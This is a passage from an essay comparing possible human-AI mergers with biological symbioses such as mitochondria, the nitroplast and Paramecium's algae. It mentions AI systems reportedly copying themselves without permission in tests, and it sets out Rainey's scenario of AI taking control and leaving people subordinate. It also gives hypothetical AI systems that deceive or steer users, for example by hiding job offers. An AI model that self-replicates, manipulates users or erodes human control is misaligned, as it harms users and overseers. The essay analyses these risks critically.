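Mutual dependence is also weak here. She may lose the ability to do some of her work without the assistant, but her leaving would hardly affect the company. Högberg (2026), in *Becoming human in the age of AI*, points out that people depended on tools long before AI. The earliest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and he thinks people cannot survive without tools of some kind. So needing an assistant would not by itself make it part of the woman.

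It is harder to say how much skill people will lose. Högberg leaves open which kinds of thinking will weaken or grow stronger as people hand more of them over to AI, and whether people are gaining new abilities or only creating dependencies for later generations. If people did lose important skills, the partnership would become harder to leave, but the company's interests would not necessarily move closer to theirs.

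### A person with an adaptive implant

The implant has a closer physical connection to its user than the assistant does. Högberg notes that AI can already help some people who have lost their speech regain part of it, and that AI-powered neural devices can replace lost limbs. In the example of the paralysed man, he and the decoder adapt to each other. The decoder adjusts to his brain signals while he learns to produce signals it can use.

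This greatly reduces the opportunity for conflict. The decoder's settings suit one brain, so they would be of little use to anyone else, and they last only as long as the man uses the implant. If the decoder adjusts itself only to move the cursor where he intends, it gains nothing by taking more of his time or attention.

But the lack of conflict doesn't show that the man and his implant have the same fitness interest. His children wouldn't inherit the device or its decoder settings, and nobody copies the settings for another generation, so they hardly have a fitness interest at all. A replacement hip doesn't conflict with its owner either, and we wouldn't say that their reproductive interests match. The man and his implant might still act together very well.

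The maker has its own interests and may choose the next design because it works for more patients, costs less to produce or attracts investors. These aims will often favour an implant that works well, but they don't make the maker's future depend on one patient.

An implant can be inside someone's body while the things that keep it working, such as spare parts and software, remain outside that person's control. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant called the Argus II, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it around 2020. Some people whose implants later failed still needed them but could not get them repaired.

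An implant could also create the same conflicts as a commercial assistant. Suppose the man's decoder turns brain signals into speech and uses a commercial language model to predict his next words. If the company keeps the version whose suggestions users accept most often, that version may favour phrases that are easy to accept over those that say exactly what he means. His decoder settings would still be useful only to him, but the language model would serve many people and could spread because they like its suggestions.

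### A firm of people and AI agents

Of the three cases, the firm comes closest to reproducing as a unit, though only its agents, records and routines could pass to a new firm.

Employees and the AI provider may both benefit when the firm does well, because employees keep their jobs and the provider sells more of its service. But the losses would not be equal if the firm closed. The provider could still sell the same model to thousands of other businesses, and the employees could look for work elsewhere. What the agents have learned about the firm may disappear with it, so that information depends most on the firm's survival.

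The firm could create competition among its agents by choosing which ones to copy. Suppose it begins with equal numbers of two kinds of sales agent. In each round, a careful agent makes 50 sales, and customers return two. A pushy agent makes 60 sales, but customers return 20. The firm therefore keeps 48 sales from each careful agent and 40 from each pushy one.

If the firm copies agents in proportion to their sales before returns, pushy agents will become more common even though they are worse for the firm.

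| Rounds of copying | Share of pushy agents | Average sales kept per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44.0 |
| 1 | 55% | 43.6 |
| 5 | 71% | 42.3 |
| 10 | 86% | 41.1 |

Counting sales after returns would reverse this selection. Copying every kind of agent at the same rate, and judging only the firm's total success, would stop it. Managers can make such changes because they control which agents the firm copies. This supports Boudry and Friederich's point about domestication. But managers have to notice the problem first, which would be much harder if the damage took years to appear.

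The firm easily meets the criterion of functional division of labour, since its AI agents may write software or answer customers while its people negotiate contracts and take legal responsibility. It may also be unable to operate if it loses all its agents or all its people. But any single employee or agent is easier to replace, so this dependence, like that in a city, does little to align their fitness interests with the firm's.

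### Could the parts share one mind?

For the separate question of cognitive unity, Shi proposes five levels of integration, based on how people and AI handle information together.

| Level | How the person and AI are connected | Shi's view of its present status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without reorganising how she usually thinks | Current tools |
| 2. Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, while the person sets the goals and judges the result | Common |
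| 3. Recurrent functional coupling | They develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
| 4. Partial informational integration | Shared records make what they do next depend on their history together, and they correct some of each other's errors | Possible with AI agents and in workflows |
| 5. Constitutive cognitive integration | They maintain and revise shared memories of events, and use them for many kinds of thinking | Not established |

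Shi doesn't claim that every partnership moves through these levels in order. The woman and her assistant would probably be at the second or third level, or at the fourth if the assistant kept detailed records and both regularly corrected them. A firm could reach the fourth level in the same way.

The implant would probably fit the third level, because the man and the decoder adapt to each other over time. Being inside his head would not be enough to put it at the fifth, because physical closeness doesn't by itself create cognitive unity. The decoder may represent how he intends to move, but it doesn't share his memories of events or help him use them for other purposes.

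Shi gives an example of stronger evidence, in which the woman and her assistant both have a record of a difficult meeting. Her later recollections would have to change the assistant's record, and the assistant's reminders would have to change what she remembers or concludes. They would also need to use the shared record in other activities, such as planning her next project or deciding whether to trust a colleague, and she would still have to be able to correct the record.

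Shi calls for long-term studies that can distinguish real integration from simple dependence, handing over mental work, and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily. Even partial integration has risks. If the assistant wrongly records that the woman agreed to something, the error could affect later advice and eventually her own account of the event.

The fifth level also requires the shared memories to fit the person's goals and judgments, which may make it too narrow as a test of unity alone. A person and an AI system could share all their memories but use them mostly for the AI provider's benefit. They would fail to meet Shi's definition because of how they used their memories, not because they were separate. Shi acknowledges that the choice of criterion is theoretical.

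### What would it take to meet the missing criteria?

People could design partnerships that met more of the evolutionary criteria, but each change would have a cost.

| Criterion | Possible arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reproduction | Each child receives a copy of a parent's system and cannot replace it | Children lose the choice of a better or safer system |
| Aligned fitness interests | A company copies only systems whose users do well over many years | Slow, intrusive measurement and disagreement over what doing well means |
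| Suppressed internal competition | Companies stop selecting systems by engagement, and firms judge their agents by shared results | Lower revenue for some companies and less information about which agents work |
| Mutual dependence | Each AI system serves one person and ends when that person dies | High costs and no replacement if either partner fails |

For a firm to achieve shared reproduction, its employees' children would also have to join its offspring firms. This would be hereditary employment, a much greater loss of freedom than inheriting an assistant. The implant has a more practical problem, which is that the man could lose support for it if its maker closed. The maker could guard against this by setting aside money for repairs and letting others maintain the software after it closed. At a hypothetical $2,000 a year, 30 years of support would add $60,000 to the cost of each implant,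 before inflation or any return on the money. Even with this support, the man and the implant would not have joint offspring.

An AI system that served only one person would come closest to removing the horizontal route, because it could not make up for harming that person by finding another user. But the company might still base its next design on the systems that sold best. Designs would then still compete for users, even if each copy had only one user for life.

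To prevent this, the company could stop replacing the system or choose new designs only by their users' long-term outcomes. A system without updates would miss security fixes and improvements based on other people's experience. It would also be hard to leave, and being able to leave is one of her main protections against a system that serves her badly.

Even a perfect AI system serving only one person would not fully share her interest in evolutionary fitness. If the system ended when she died, its lifespan would depend on how long she lived, whether or not she had children. A dangerous pregnancy might increase her reproduction while reducing the system's expected time in service. Passing a copy to her child would bring the two interests closer, but then the system would no longer end with her.

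## Whose interests would a unified hybrid serve?

Two partners may stop competing because one has lost every other way to reproduce. Selection then favours whatever helps the pair, and the pair may come close to the unity of purpose that lets biologists treat an organism as one agent. But one partner may have gained much more than the other, or might have done better alone. To find out whose interests a merger serves, we need to compare how each partner does in it with how it did before or could have done alone.

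For microbes, "interests" can only mean fitness interests, but people also have aims that may have little to do with how many descendants they leave.

### How one partner in the complex cell lost its independence

The complex cell is the best-known merger of two unrelated partners, a bacterium and an archaeon. Archaea are microbes that look much like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterium became the mitochondrion more than 1.5 billion years ago. *Living together* (Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek, 2026) reports that biologists still debate how many partners took part, what they were and in what order they joined.

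The bacterium lost its independence as it lost its genes, hundreds of which moved to the nucleus. When a bacterium broke open inside its host, pieces of its DNA could end up in the host's chromosomes. A gene that arrived this way was at first a spare copy. It could replace the original only if its protein could get into the remaining bacteria.

Getting proteins into the mitochondrion was a major obstacle. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) explains that bacteria have machinery for sending proteins out, but it can't simply run in reverse. Cells evolved new channels in the mitochondrion's membranes. Most of the proteins that pass through them carry a short extra section at one end, which works like an address label. Once a mitochondrion could import a protein, it could lose its own gene for that protein without harm.

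Human mitochondria retain only 13 genes for proteins. The nucleus has the genes for roughly 1,100 other proteins that work in mitochondria, or about 99% of them. Some of these genes never belonged to the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, so the figure measures dependence on the nucleus rather than how many genes moved there. According to Sørensen and colleagues, mitochondria in any species still code for at most 66 proteins.

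Mitochondria also need proteins from the nucleus to divide, so they can no longer reproduce by themselves.

Queller and Strassmann suggest why hosts usually prevail in such partnerships. Symbionts have fewer genes than their hosts, and they tend to live in small populations and reproduce without sex, which lets harmful mutations build up. As a symbiont loses genes, it has fewer ways to resist the host.

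It is still hard to say that the bacterium lost. Its descendants, the mitochondria, live in the cells of almost every animal, plant and fungus, so the merger served its fitness interest if we measure that by number of descendants. But those descendants can no longer live or reproduce by themselves, and they have lost nearly all the abilities that once served that interest.

The bacterial genes that moved to the nucleus also acquired different interests from those that stayed in the mitochondria. Suppose a woman has two sons and a daughter, and all three have children. Her mitochondrial genes can reach her grandchildren only through the daughter, while her nuclear genes can reach them through all three. Bacterial genes in the nucleus therefore benefit from the reproductive success of sons, unlike those in the mitochondria. The original bacterium no longer has a single fitness interest to compare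 with the archaeon's.

### A merger only 100 million years old

*Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) reports a much younger case, in which a bacterium inside the single-celled alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* has become an organelle. This organelle, which its discoverers call the *nitroplast*, turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. Only three earlier mergers are known to have turned bacteria into organelles. They produced mitochondria, plastids and the photosynthetic compartments of an amoeba called *Paulinella*.

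UC Santa Cruz's *Scientists discover first nitrogen-fixing organelle* (2024) traces the discovery to 1998, when Jonathan Zehr found a short piece of the bacterium's DNA in Pacific seawater. Kyoko Hagino later made more than 300 sampling trips before she could grow the host alga in the laboratory. Each alga has one nitroplast, which divides in step with the cell and passes to its offspring.

Tyler Coale compared the proteins in isolated nitroplasts with those in the whole alga to find out how far the two had merged. About half of the nitroplast's proteins came from the host, according to Berkeley Lab (2024). Sørensen and colleagues report more than 350 imported proteins. Many perform functions that the bacterium has lost, and most carry a label that probably directs them to the nitroplast.

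Unlike the ancestor of mitochondria, this bacterium apparently became dependent without transferring genes to the host's nucleus. Researchers have found no sign that any moved, so the host's proteins must come from other genes. A partner can therefore lose control of its own maintenance even if none of its genes enter the host's genome.

The dependence is also unequal. The nitroplast can no longer photosynthesise and takes its carbon from the alga. But when researchers supply nitrogen compounds, the alga can lose its nitroplast and survive. In the open ocean, where usable nitrogen is often scarce, the alga probably needs the nitroplast much more.

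### Do the algae inside *Paramecium* benefit?

Mitochondria cannot live alone, so nobody can measure how well they would do without their hosts. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism common in ponds, allows a better test because it and the green *Chlorella* algae inside it can each live without the other. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* puts the number of algae in each cell at 300 to 500. The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen. When the host divides, its daughter cells inherit the algae.

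Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, used this to test whether both partners benefit. They grew *Paramecium* with and without algae, at light levels from darkness to bright light and with either plentiful or scarce bacteria to eat. They also grew the algae alone at the same light levels. They then compared the growth rates of hosts with and without algae, and compared the total number of algae living inside hosts with the number in the algae-only cultures.

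| Light | Effect of the algae on the host | What happened to the algae |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful: hosts with algae died faster than they reproduced | Hosts carried fewer algae than in low light |
| Low to intermediate | No benefit | Hosts carried the most algae, and some algae escaped |
| Bright | Beneficial: hosts grew about twice as fast with plentiful food and five times as fast with scarce food | Hosts carried the fewest algae, while algae grown alone were most abundant |

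The partnership left the algae worst off in bright light, where the host gained most. Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both benefited and concluded that the host exploits the algae.

The host contains fewer algae in bright light, but the light seems unlikely to be harming them, because algae grown alone became more abundant as the light increased. A better explanation is that each alga makes more sugar in bright light, so the host needs fewer of them and keeps their numbers down. The algae also photosynthesised less efficiently inside the host at every light level, as they would if the host restricted their nitrogen. This evidence is indirect, because nobody could measure the flow of nitrogen between the partners.

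The experiment also left out some of the dangers of a pond. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that predators or parasites might make life inside the host more beneficial for the algae. Jenkins (2024), in *Mutualism on the edge*, describes the partnership as generally good for both partners and notes that the host protects its algae from predators and viruses. The laboratory result shows that a lasting partnership can be bad for one partner in some conditions, but not that the algae do worse overall in nature.

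Jenkins agrees that the partners' fitness interests are not aligned. The host keeps each alga in a separate compartment, which it can turn into a digestive one if the alga stops being useful. But the algae have some defence, because digesting many of them at once releases RNA that interferes with the host's own genes and so harms the host. Jenkins compares the resulting stability to a stalemate.

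The host's behaviour is compatible with the algae passing from parent to offspring, because inheritance mainly restrains the partner that is inherited. In earlier experiments, this kind of transmission made viruses and other partners less harmful. An alga that kills its host loses its own route to the next generation, but a host can lose some of its algae and still reproduce. Likewise, passing an AI system from parent to child would not by itself protect whichever partner had less control.

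Many partnerships may even begin with exploitation. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues argue in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) that exploitation is a simpler route to mutualism than cooperation from the start. The host initially gains at its partner's expense, and benefits to both evolve later. If so, an unequal beginning doesn't rule out a fairer partnership, though it may take a long time for the partner that loses at first to benefit.

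### Could people become the subordinate partner?

Rainey uses the complex cell to warn that people might not control a merger with AI just because they started it. In every known transition, the parts lost autonomy, and in the complex cell one partner lost far more than the other. Selection on a whole depends on how well it reproduces, regardless of where its parts came from. Control would therefore probably go to whichever part is best able to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. If that part were AI, people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate parts of the whole.

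He describes how this could start in businesses that copy themselves through their AI systems. Such a business would tend to hire, train and keep people who follow the AI's routines. Suppose a chain of clinics uses an AI system that allows ten minutes per patient, and a nurse regularly spends twenty with those who are frightened. If clinics that keep to the schedule earn more and open more branches, the chain may replace her with someone who sees patients faster. Her medical skills are the same, but the business no longer has a use for the extra time she gives frightened patients, which is the part of the job she cares about most.

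Rainey's warning applies only if people and AI become a single evolutionary individual, and none of the present-day hybrids described earlier is one. He seems right that selection would not favor people for having made AI. But the biological cases are weaker evidence that a creation could take control of its makers. The archaeon didn't make the bacterium, and in *Paramecium* and the nitroplast's alga, as in the usual account of the complex cell, the outer partner gained most of the control. When a body does produce a new lineage, as in transmissible cancer, the lineage has escaped from the body instead of taking control of it.

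It is also unclear who would be on the outside in a human-AI hybrid. A brain implant is inside a person, whose body supplies it with signals. In a firm or society that an AI system coordinates, people are more like the parts inside. The second arrangement is closer to the one Rainey worries about, because the system could affect which people join, what they learn and whether they stay.

Michael Hochberg, who wrote the 2025 paper on human-AI individuality with Rainey, is less worried. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He points out that many past transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

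This is a good reason not to treat every loss of autonomy as a disaster. People already give up some autonomy to live under laws, and most are safer for it. But complexity and stability are advantages for the whole, not necessarily for its parts. The partnership between *Paramecium* and its algae is stable too, yet in the laboratory those algae did worse than algae living alone. Even if a merger produced a flourishing whole, we would need to know what it did to people to tell whether it threatened them.

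A stronger reason for reassurance is that people now control how AI is copied. Companies decide which models to train, how many copies to run and when to retire them, much as *Paramecium* limits its algae. Queller and Strassmann suggest that a partner can keep control by starting out with a resource the other needs, as a legume does with the carbon it supplies to its root bacteria. By this comparison, people are the host, because they own the computers and supply the electricity.

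However, the people who control copying are mostly not the people who use AI. A company could keep a system that earns money at its users' expense, and the users could not directly stop the company from making more copies. The comparison would also fail if AI systems regularly copied themselves without permission, as some have reportedly done in tests.

Even a partner that keeps control can become dependent on the other. Minter, Lowe and colleagues found evidence that *Paramecium* is more likely than its algae to evolve dependence on their partnership. A dependent host could still limit its algae, but could no longer get rid of them all without harming itself.

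People could face a similar problem with AI. Suppose a company's AI system causes $200,000 of harm a day, but switching it off would stop the company's work and cost $1 million a day. The company can switch it off, but will lose less money by leaving it on. If the company kept enough trained staff to reduce the cost of a shutdown to $100,000 a day, switching the system off would be cheaper. The ability to stop copying or running AI therefore protects people best if they can still manage without it.

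The Max Planck Institute's statement makes a related point, that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. Unlike microbes, people can deliberately change the terms of a merger, although the companies and users who would have to agree may want different things.

### Fitness interests are not values

So far, we have judged how well a partner does by how many descendants or copies it leaves. A person's *values* are what she cares about, such as her friends, her work, honesty or the freedom to make her own decisions. These can conflict with her fitness interest. For example, people who use contraception because they want a small family may leave fewer descendants, and most would not consider this a failure.

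A hybrid could therefore serve a person's fitness interest perfectly and still override her values. Suppose an AI system can spread only when parents pass a copy to each of their children. A woman wants one child and a career as a cellist. One version of the system helps her achieve both, so she passes on one copy. Another version hides job offers from distant orchestras and keeps suggesting that she will regret having a small family, so she gives up the cello and has three children, each with a copy.

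The second version leaves three times as many copies, and three times as many children inherit the woman's genes. Neither partner reproduces more at the other's expense. If 1% of families start with this version and the threefold difference persists, 71% will have it after five generations. Selection would favour it because the partners' fitness interests are well aligned.

Queller and Strassmann's rule against counting "slaves and dupes" as parts of an organism would not necessarily exclude this pair, because the rule concerns only benefits to fitness. By that measure, the system could evolve to be an excellent partner to the woman's family, even if she could reasonably say that it had deceived her and taken away the life she wanted.

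Her descendants might disagree with her. After several generations with the same system, most people might want large families and welcome its advice, because of how it had raised them or because genes for wanting children had spread. The system would then serve people's values, which it had helped to produce. Evolutionary theory can explain why the descendants were content, but it can't settle whether their judgment should count for more than hers.

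The opposite case is more ordinary. A retired man without children spends ten years translating his grandmother's letters. He and an AI assistant each translate every letter, and he chooses whichever version sounds more like her. He enjoys the work and ends up with the book he wanted.

This partnership fails every evolutionary test. It has no offspring, and the man gives nobody a copy of the assistant's records. The company would benefit if he bought a more expensive service, and nothing prevents it from changing the assistant to encourage this. He and the assistant do the same job, with no division of labour, and either could finish it alone. But the man decides what the book should say, and the assistant helps him say it.
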